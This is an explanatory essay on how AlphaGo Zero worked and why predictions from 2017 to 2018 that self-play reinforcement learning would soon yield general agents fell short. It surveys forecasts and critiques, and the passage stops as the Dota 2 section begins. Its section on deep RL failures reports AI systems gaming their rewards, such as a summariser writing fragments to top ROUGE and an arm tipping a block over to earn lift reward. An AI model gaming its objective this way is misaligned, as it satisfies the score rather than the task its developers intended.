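# Expectations that reinforcement learning would soon produce general agents, and what happened from 2017 to 2022

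## Reinforcement learning, self-play and what AlphaGo Zero showed

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Much other machine learning uses labelled examples, such as photographs that a person has marked as cats or dogs, and the program learns to reproduce the labels. RL needs a task, a way to score attempts at it, and usually a very large number of attempts, but no labelled examples.

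In October 2017 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without seeing any human games. Some researchers expected the same method to lead soon to capable robots, to agents for open-ended worlds, and perhaps to general intelligence. Over the next five years laboratories tried it in video games, in robotics and on the web, but progress towards general agents (single systems that can pursue many kinds of goals in settings they were not specifically trained for) came mostly from language models that learned from human text. Laboratories now apply reinforcement learning to those language models, and the expectation of 2017 has returned. Judging that expectation requires knowing fairly exactly what AlphaGo Zero did and what it was given.

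### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning divides a task into an agent and an environment. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. In Go, the agent is a player, the state is the board position, and an action places a stone. The reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero at most steps.

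The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in a situation. A value function estimates the future reward, or the chance of winning, from a situation. In deep RL, a neural network computes the policy, the value function or both. The network is in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

The basic learning rule is to repeat what went better than expected. Suppose the value function puts a position at 0.2, the agent plays some move, and it goes on to win, for a reward of 1. The result beat the forecast by 0.8, so training makes that move more likely, with a strength proportional to 0.8. After a loss the result would have fallen short by 1.2, and the move would become less likely. In symbols, if G is the reward that followed action a in state s, V(s) the forecast and θ the network's parameters:

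change in θ = step size × (G − V(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and the last factor is the direction of parameter change that increases that probability. Meanwhile, the forecast V(s) moves towards G.

In a long game this rule learns slowly, because a single result is the only feedback on hundreds of moves. Dwarkesh Patel's study cards, *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), illustrate this with two evenly matched policies that play 100 games of about 300 moves each. Perhaps one game is decided by a move that really was better, and the other fifty or so wins are luck. A learner that imitates the winners then has one useful example among some 30,000 moves. This is the credit assignment problem, and much of AlphaGo Zero's design is a way around it.

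In self-play, a system trains with copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents or partners. Before 2017, programs had already used it for backgammon, checkers, chess, Scrabble and poker, generally with hand-designed input features. In Go, two programs that learned by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No computer could check every possible game. With up to 361 options a move and perhaps 300 moves a game, there are on the order of 361³⁰⁰ possible games, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

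DeepMind's first AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Both versions first learned by copying recorded human moves (imitation learning), then improved through self-play. The recorded moves came from 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017).

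AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), lists three further simplifications. The program's only input was the stones on the board, without hand-designed features. It used one neural network instead of its predecessors' two. It also dropped "rollouts", the fast games that older programs played to the end to estimate which player was ahead.

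### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the full method. It centres on a neural network that takes in a board position, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. The network outputs a list p of 362 move probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. Both outputs are useless at first because the network's parameters start out random.

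Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move a in the tree it keeps a prior probability P(a), copied from the network's output; a visit count N(a); and an average value Q(a) over the positions that the search has reached through that move. One simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest score:

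score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

The total covers all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The simulation uses the same formula to choose each move until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position to produce move probabilities and a value. The program then retraces its path, adding one to each visit count and including the new value in each average, with the sign adjusted for whichever player was to move.

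In the formula, Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely visited. This term shrinks as N(a) grows, so the search relies on the network's probabilities early and on its own results later. Those probabilities also keep the search from wasting visits on hopeless moves, and the network's value estimates mean the search need not play every line to the end. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

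The search produces a visit count for each move, and dividing each count by the total gives a new list of probabilities, π. For variety, the program chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random according to π. After that, it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that any legal move had some chance of being tried.

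When the game ends, the rules give the result z, +1 or −1 from each player's point of view. Every position in the game then yields a training example with two targets, π and z. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value forecast towards the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves, pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The third, which has a small weight k, penalizes large parameters, a standard way to avoid fitting the examples too closely.

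The improved network strengthens the search, the stronger search produces better games, and the cycle repeats. In the original system, each round of self-play produced 25,000 games, and training drew its examples from the most recent 500,000. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent.

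A search with the network's help usually finds stronger moves than the network alone. Training then teaches the network to predict the result of a 1,600-simulation search without searching, and the next search uses the updated network. No theorem guarantees a gain at each step. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the system in 2026, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Eric Jang*, 2026) that if the value forecasts are bad, the search can return worse moves than the network alone. The process stays on course because real games finish. Forecasts become accurate first for late positions, where the winner is nearly obvious, and the search carries that accuracy back to earlier ones.

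### An example with three moves

In this example, a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C, and c is 1. The table uses invented numbers to show the search after 100 simulations.

| Move | Network's prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10 / 31 = 0.194 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.30 × 10 / 61 = 0.049 | 0.299 |
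| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 × 10 / 11 = 0.091 | 0.291 |

The network favoured A, so the search tried A often at first. It then found that positions after B were better and shifted most of its visits to B. Simulation 101 goes to B again because B's score is slightly higher. The scores are close because each visit to a move lowers that move's exploration term, which makes the search more likely to try another move next.

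The visit shares are π = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), against the network's p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). With natural logarithms, the policy term of the loss is 1.106. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would fall to 0.898, its minimum for these targets. Training pushes A down and B up by equal amounts and leaves C unchanged. If the network had also forecast v = 0.1 and the player went on to win, the value term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training would raise the forecast for this position. If the player lost instead, the term would be 1.21, and training would lower the forecast.

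AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to bring its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search, whether the player won or lost. Under the basic rule of reinforcement learning, a lost game counts against every move in it, including the good ones. In AlphaGo Zero, the search supplied a separate correction for each position, so a game of 250 moves gave 250 corrections. The final result trained only the network's forecast of who would win.

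### Results in Go, chess and shogi

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days, and after 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. The longer run lasted 40 days and used a network twice as deep. The last opponent for this larger version was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it had first been trained on human games and used hand-designed features.

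*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero estimated the expected result of a game, to allow for draws, and updated a single network continuously, without the 55 per cent test. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not rotate and reflect its training positions to exploit the symmetry of the Go board. It played against the world-champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

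| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
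| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times depended on a great deal of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's special-purpose chips for neural networks, and trained on 64 more of a newer type. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, a blog analysis, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used roughly 2,000 TPUs in parallel, since the published figures of five million games, 250 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move come to about 6,000 days of computing. In its matches, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs.

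*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final AlphaZero paper, gave stronger evidence for the chess result. The 2017 match against Stockfish had allowed one minute a move. The new match gave each side three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. It also won by large margins against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. In Go, AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

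Two comparisons in the AlphaGo Zero paper help to explain where the program's strength came from. In the first, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves of human players. It matched professional moves more often than the self-play network did, 54 per cent of the time against 49, but the self-play program was beating it within a day. The second comparison removed the search, which still accounted for much of the program's strength after 29 million games of self-play. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning, the full program scored 5,185 after 40 days of training. Its network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, scored 3,055, a little below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

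AlphaZero's generality was also limited. One algorithm with almost the same settings mastered Go, chess and shogi, though the last two suit the network less well. Their rules depend on where a piece stands, and a queen can cross the board in one move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that generality and strength can go together. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters, and the chess network could not play Go.

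### The fall in cost

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimated that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years and that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years (years on a single graphics processor). Wu's own program, KataGo, also started from random play and surpassed ELF after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of ELF's total. That comparison is based on the same type of GPU and a rough count of the computation in self-play. AlphaZero ran on different chips, so KataGo can only be compared with it loosely.

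Several of KataGo's efficiency gains came from learning more from each game. The value forecast learns from "only one noisy binary result per entire game", in Wu's words, so more games would help it, even if they were played quickly. But the policy needs long searches to learn anything new. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a quarter of its moves and a much shorter one on the rest, and trained only on positions with a full search. It also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board at the end. When a player loses because of a misjudgement in one corner, these predictions show where the error was, which the result alone does not.

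Wu removed each technique in turn and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength. It took 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score predictions, 1.55 times without the features specific to Go, and 1.37 times without the mixture of long and short searches. Multiplying the factors for all the measured techniques gives about nine, which Wu thought was an underestimate because the tests lasted only two days. Some of the remaining gap probably came from engineering.

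It is less certain how far such savings carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo but cautions that the best way to divide computing effort in Go may not be the best in chess. The computation used to train the strongest players also did not shrink. By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days of training, compared with 513 for the version that beat ELF, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

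By 2026 one person on sabbatical could afford to do this kind of work. Jang told Patel that what had taken a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute", partly because language models write much of the code. The comparison somewhat overstates the fall in cost, because DeepMind also had to discover that the method worked, and Jang recommends starting from games by human experts or an existing Go program before attempting to learn from nothing.

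### What the game supplied

Silver and colleagues described their approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". They listed the knowledge of Go they had built in: the rules, the scoring, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. AlphaZero worked without the symmetries. The algorithm relied much more on six other properties of the game.

The program can search ahead because it has the rules of Go. It can compute the exact board that would follow a move, and the legal replies, before playing it. (MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor, learned a substitute for the rules from experience.) The rules are also fixed, so training can reuse earlier games as valid examples of how Go works.

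The rules of Go fit into a short program, which serves as a perfect simulator and makes practice fast and cheap. The three-day run comprised about two trillion simulations, assuming 4.9 million games, 250 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move. Because the simulated game was identical to real Go, AlphaGo Zero kept whatever skill it had acquired in simulation when it played AlphaGo.

In Go, both players see the whole board, so each point in the search tree can stand for one position with one value. The network can judge that position from the board and its recent history alone. In poker, as Patel notes, the worth of a hand depends on earlier bets and bluffs. It also depends on cards the player cannot see, so the same visible table can fit many situations.

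Go has few enough legal moves that the network can give each possible move its own output. If the search spread its 1,600 simulations evenly, it would visit each of the 362 moves more than four times, but in practice the network's priors concentrate the simulations on a handful of moves. A partial text has no such short list of continuations, which is one reason tree search has not carried over to language models.

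Every game has a definite winner. DeepMind stopped unfinished games at 722 moves, a mechanical counting rule decided the result, and the 7.5 points White receives for moving second rule out a tie. That result is the z in the loss function, and it gives every position in the game an exact label without human labeling or judging. All the other numbers in the loop are the network's own estimates or averages of them, so facts about winning enter the training only through z.

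Finally, whatever helps one player hurts the other equally, so a single value forecast serves both with a change of sign. Such games also have an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, and this gives self-play a definite target. Self-play also always provides an opponent of the right strength, because the program plays a copy of itself. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results, but would win about half the games against an equal. Even AlphaGo Zero's first games, in which both sides moved at random, had a winner and a loser, so every game produced a reward, although Go gives one only at the end. As the program grew stronger, so did its opponent, and DeepMind did not have to design harder exercises.

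## What people predicted in 2017 and 2018

People who expected AlphaGo Zero's method to spread made predictions ranging from help with a few scientific problems to general intelligence. Most of them knew that few problems outside board games offer exact rules, a perfect simulator and a definite winner at the end of every attempt, but they disagreed about how much this would matter.

### Proteins, materials and robots

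DeepMind claimed fairly little. At the press briefing for AlphaGo Zero, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the method "good enough to make some real progress on some real problems", according to Nature's October 2017 news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. His main example was protein folding, which involves working out the three-dimensional shape that a chain of amino acids takes. Like Go, folding has known rules, a well-described goal and too many possible answers to check one by one. Several researchers had already left the AlphaGo team to work on such applications. In the longer term, similar algorithms might also help with quantum chemistry, materials design and robotics, according to the report.

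David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, said that to handle real-world tasks in general, the system would have to learn from less data and experience. It would also have to learn the rules of a task for itself. Hassabis thought AlphaGo Zero could do that, saying "it would just extend the learning time a lot". MuZero met the requirement about rules two years later, at least for games. Learning from less experience was harder, and it matters most for robots, because they cannot repeat a task five million times in three days, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

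Silver also concluded that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available", because AlphaGo Zero ran on a tenth as many chips as its predecessors and trained in days instead of months. But that count includes only the chips used to play matches, and training used far more. AlphaGo Zero also learned from a very large amount of data, which it generated itself instead of taking from human games.

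Quanta Magazine went further, writing that by freeing AI from human knowledge, the breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become". Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in the work, explained to the magazine that a system that learns to imitate people can at best imitate them, and will never reach some insights that way in many complex situations. This is a good argument that imitation has limits, but it leaves open how a system that starts with no knowledge would find its first successes outside a game like Go, where even random play produces a winner.

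Some academics shared the excitement. In *AlphaZero just wants to play*, a February 2018 essay from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, Wattenhofer wrote that AI researchers had cried wolf too often, "but the wolf is really here, and it has a name: AlphaZero". He expected a lasting effect on society but named no task or date, so his prediction is hard to test.

### Turning compute into data

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and research director of OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, made the most ambitious case for self-play. In the abstract of his talk *Meta Learning and Self Play*, he credited it with providing a finely graded curriculum, a possibly endless incentive to improve, and a way to convert compute into data.

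In a 2018 lecture at MIT, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Sutskever argued that processors would soon become much faster, so a method that turned computation into training data would become very valuable. Labelled examples are scarce, but a program that plays itself produces new games for as long as its processors run. Self-play also provides a curriculum, he argued, because the opponent is always evenly matched. Agents have an incentive to keep improving because they are in an arms race, like predators and prey, in which each agent's improvement makes the other's problem harder.

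His evidence came mainly from games. A 1992 program had learned backgammon by self-play well enough to beat the world champion. AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go, and in about five months an OpenAI bot had gone from random play to beating a world champion at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. He also showed one small case of transfer, the use of skill from one task in another. OpenAI had trained two simulated humanoids to push each other out of a ring. When the researchers removed one and applied large random forces to the other, it kept its balance. The two tasks were similar, though, since both required the humanoid to stay upright while being pushed.

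Sutskever told the MIT audience that the biggest open question was how to get agents out of self-play and have them solve tasks that people had specified. He told another audience that year that he had hoped to fine-tune the wrestlers on some useful physical task, but that this "hasn't been done" (Hart, 2018, *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*).

Sutskever based his speculation about general intelligence on a theory of human evolution. In his account, human brains grew quickly over the past two million years because standing in the tribe came to matter more for survival than lions and tigers did. When the main problem is other creatures with large brains, a slightly larger brain helps. He reasoned that a rich enough environment with many agents should therefore produce language, negotiation, trade and politics. If fully general intelligence could plausibly emerge in such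 a society, and if the Dota bot's rapid improvement carried over, the agents' competence should rise very fast. At MIT he called this "a speculative digression". In the ScaledML talk he asked whether self-play could lead "all the way from where we are right now to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

The second assumption is the weak point. The Dota bot improved quickly in a game with fixed rules, a simulator and a score, but a society of agents has no score for general intelligence. When someone at MIT asked whether the agents would need an accurate simulation of the physical world, Sutskever replied that if they did, "we'd be in trouble". He compared the simulation to a school, where agents would learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist before partly starting again in the real world and continuing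 to train. He already had a modest version of this for robots. Researchers had randomly varied the friction and masses in a simulator so that the policy learned to infer the physics, and a real robot arm could then push a hockey puck to a target.

Another questioner called the state of generative language modelling "pretty abysmal". Sutskever agreed that it was far from great but predicted that "simply training bigger, deeper language models will go surprisingly far". That approach needed no self-play, and his prediction describes the route OpenAI took better than anything in the main part of the lecture.

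He also wrote, in an email of 12 July 2017 that OpenAI later published, that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI had just learned from the Dota project that it would need much more compute than it had imagined. He did not say in the email when AGI would be built, and the published passage does not link the estimate to self-play.

### A dispute about speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence about how fast AI would advance. He and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might quickly outgrow the rest of the world. According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson thought that progress depends on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialized components from many companies. On that view, no one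 laboratory should get far ahead.

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero did not fit this view. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people built up over centuries and got a stronger program. The program had a simple design and came from one laboratory rather than a market in components. Computer Go had also gone from no real threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against gains that fast. His original case for foom relied on AI systems that improve themselves, but he saw something similar happen with AlphaGo Zero without any self-improvement.

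His claim about generality was narrow. "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI", he wrote, and he accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He also anticipated the reply that the real world might contain many facts that even a very fast learner could only gather slowly. He thought it dangerous to rely on this, and he wanted anyone who believed it to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

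Hanson's answer focused mostly on whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science had already produced many simple, general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat people at particular jobs in many fields. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. In his experience, software that does many things combines simple tools in complicated ways, so the details matter more than the architecture. He judged that progress, averaged over all fields, was slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries. He conceded that neither position was easy to refute.

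Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted that self-play would produce a general agent. Yudkowsky's conclusion about speed could be right even if the next fast advance came from a different method, and Hanson's doubts would apply to almost any single method. The most useful part of the exchange for judging reinforcement learning is the reply that Yudkowsky anticipated. A program can discover Go strategy by playing itself because the rules determine the answer to every question about Go, but it cannot discover the boiling point of ethanol that way, or where to find the button for changing a flight on an airline's website.

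### Where deep reinforcement learning was failing

The best-documented criticism came from Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. He liked to tell people that reinforcement learning could not solve their problem, and thought he was right at least 70 per cent of the time. He collected his reasons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* in February 2018.

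Reinforcement learning systems needed far more practice than people to learn a video game. The standard test used 57 Atari games. Researchers trained a separate copy of the system on each game, expressed its score as a percentage of a human player's, and took the median. Rainbow, a DeepMind system from 2017, passed 100 per cent after about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Most people pick up these games in a few minutes. Rainbow was still a large improvement, since the previous record-holder had needed 70 million frames and DeepMind's original Atari system of 2015 had not reached 100 per cent after 200 million.

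Older methods often did better than deep RL. In 2012 researchers had made simulated robots move convincingly without any training, by using the physics simulator to plan each action in near real time. On Atari, ordinary tree search with the game's own emulator easily outscored a trained network. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair, because only the planners could look ahead in a perfect model. AlphaGo Zero had that advantage too, so it may not be typical of deep RL. Boston Dynamics' robots relied mostly on classical control, though many people assumed they used reinforcement learning.

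Reward design was another problem. A reward for finishing the whole task matches exactly what the designer wants, but an untrained system may never earn it. Designers usually respond with a shaped reward, which gives partial credit along the way, but the system can then learn the wrong thing. One team trained a simulated arm to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for the lifting stage depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and one policy learned to raise that face by tipping the block over. The software company Salesforce trained a system to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human summaries. The system got the highest ROUGE score by writing sentence fragments, and the company chose another model.

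Even with a correct reward, an agent could learn the wrong behaviour. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed, and in one run it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guessed that the policy, moving at random, first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a hard push produced a flip and slightly more reward. In his account, once it was flipping reliably, wriggling along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. The policy's own behaviour supplied its training data, so a bad habit produced more examples of the same habit. Researchers call this a local optimum, a solution that any small change makes worse even though a much better one exists.

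Results also depended on luck. Irpan ran the same program ten times on a task with one pendulum and one motor, using different random numbers each time, and three runs failed. His essay quotes Andrej Karpathy, who wrote while at OpenAI that supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, "wants to work" whereas "RL must be forced to work". Karpathy had needed about six weeks to get a basic algorithm working half the time on a set of standard problems.

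The skills that systems learned were often narrow. In one experiment, pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other. When a player from one pair faced a player from another, both played badly, although the pairs had differed only in their random starting numbers. AlphaGo and AlphaZero had avoided this problem. Irpan suspected that self-play works best when both sides learn at the same pace, because otherwise the faster learner exploits the weaknesses of one opponent. OpenAI's Universe project had tried to provide a much wider range of training tasks, but he had heard that this was too difficult.

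Irpan said he chose his examples because they were failures, so his essay cannot show how often deep RL failed overall. Its list of conditions that favour success is more informative. The successes mostly had nearly unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, competitive self-play, and a reward that was either hard to cheat or came often. Go did not need to be simplified, and it met all the other conditions.

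The essay was also fairly hopeful. Irpan expected the field's future to lie in transferring what systems had learned from earlier tasks, once they could learn single tasks reliably. He suggested giving systems a better prior, meaning the knowledge and tendencies they have before trial and error begins. He also liked the first AlphaGo's approach of learning from human examples and then using reinforcement learning. He later changed his mind about how quickly AI would advance.

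### Objections to learning from scratch

Others thought that learning from scratch was the wrong goal. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, asked readers to imagine someone who has never played any game. A friend explains the legal moves of a board game, but not what they mean or how scoring works, and the person learns the rest by losing thousands of times. Kurenkov wrote that most reinforcement learning still worked this way, although nobody would teach a person like that.

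He called Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem", because apart from its huge number of possible moves, it has every property that makes a task easy to learn. He therefore thought that predictions of imminent general intelligence based only on AlphaGo could "be safely dismissed". Dota 2 was much harder, but a program could still simulate it, and the bots played through a software interface, so they did not need vision or motor control.

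Kurenkov also argued that human examples or instructions need not limit how good a system eventually becomes. A system can begin by copying people and then improve by trial and error, which directly answers Singh's argument about imitation. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, but Master used hand-designed features as well as human games, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said he thought DeepMind overstated its claims that its programs started *tabula rasa* (as a blank slate) and reached superhuman level "without human examples or guidance". He wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to innateness, the structure that a system has before it learns. He had a point about the starting conditions, because people gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the tree search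 and a network suited to grids. But this does not show that more built-in structure would have helped. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board and still outperformed AlphaGo Zero.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company has put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes, raised a more practical objection in *My Dated Predictions*. Brooks (2018) wrote that people underestimate how long a technology takes to reach ordinary use after its first demonstration. He later made much the same complaint as Marcus. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) wrote that when researchers say a system learned all by itself, they forget that they chose the task, the reward and the simulator.

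### Forecasts with dates

Most of these arguments came without dates. The largest set of dated forecasts is in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a survey of 352 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and more than a year before AlphaGo Zero. Respondents estimated when AI would reach each of a random selection of milestones. The table shows when the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50 per cent chance of having been reached.

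| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players at StarCraft II | 6.0 | 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 | 2024 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 | 2025 |
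| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game like a human novice within ten minutes | 12.4 | 2028 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | 2034 |

The respondents expected robots to fold laundry at about the time that programs mastered StarCraft, which suggests that they did not see physical skill as much harder than a difficult game. They were more cautious about sample efficiency, and thought that mastering Go with a human amount of practice was almost three times as far off as StarCraft. The survey's Go question included an estimate that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero played nearly a hundred times as many in its three-day run.

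The dates are rough. Between 24 and 44 people answered each question in the table. Grace and colleagues also got different answers when they asked for the chance of success by a given year than when they asked for the year in which a given chance would be reached, and they averaged the two. The typical researcher did not expect general intelligence soon. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that, within 45 years, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

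Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, made one-year forecasts in January 2017 and scored them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. His twelve forecasts averaged 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every event a 50 per cent chance, and all his mistakes were overestimates of progress.

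His most accurate forecasts were of Atari scores. He extended the existing trend and gave an 80 per cent chance that the best median score would end the year between 300 and 500 per cent of human level. A system called Ape-X reached 434 per cent, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result with computing power comparable to theirs was Rainbow's 223 per cent, so the forecast would have been wrong if computing power had stayed constant.

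Brundage gave a 70 per cent chance each to "impressive transfer learning" and to superhuman scores in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Neither happened. He also gave a 60 per cent chance that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three of the annual StarCraft tournament for bots, and the best one came fourth. He had mistaken the popularity of transfer learning as a research topic for a sign of quick progress. He was right about scores in games on which the systems had trained, but wrong to expect that their skill would carry over to anything else. Twelve forecasts over one year are too few to prove much, but laboratories needed this kind of transfer to get from games to general agents. One forecast was still open in January 2018, which gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of that year.

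Brooks expected slower progress. In January 2018 he predicted that the technical press would start reporting the limits of game-playing reinforcement learning by the end of the year, and he later cited articles that had done so. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026. Nobody had demonstrated such a robot by mid-2026, according to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

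Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts could fail only if progress was faster than he expected, unlike most of Brundage's, which could fail if it was slower. Brooks's doubts about reinforcement learning did not help him foresee the success of language models. In 2021 he called GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, a mirage that could never be part of a serious product, and products built on its successors soon proved him wrong.

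### Five predictions

The optimists' hopes come down to five predictions, only some of which had dates.

1. The methods would carry over to robots. Nature reported this as a longer-term possibility, with no year. The 2016 survey did give years, about 2022 for laundry and 2024 for LEGO, but for AI in general and not for reinforcement learning in particular.
2. Skills from self-play would transfer to other tasks. For Sutskever this was a hope and an open research question. Brundage's broader forecast of impressive transfer learning had a deadline, the end of 2017, and missed it.
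3. Agents could learn to use computers and the web as if they were games. This was the idea behind OpenAI's Universe, and it was a hope without a deadline. The closest dated forecast was the survey's 2028 for novice-level play at an unfamiliar computer game.
4. Human data would become unnecessary. Quanta Magazine came closest to saying this in general terms, and gave no date. DeepMind had shown it only for Go, chess and shogi.
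5. Self-play might lead to general intelligence. Sutskever's ScaledML talk raised this as a speculative question. He had put a price on the hardware for AGI but named no year, and the survey's 45 years applied to AI by any method.

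## Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2017 to 2019

After Go, OpenAI and DeepMind each chose a commercial strategy game as their next large test of reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. Both games have professional players, so the laboratories could test their programs against very strong opponents. Both games also lack several properties that made Go suitable for AlphaGo Zero.

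### What the games added and what they kept

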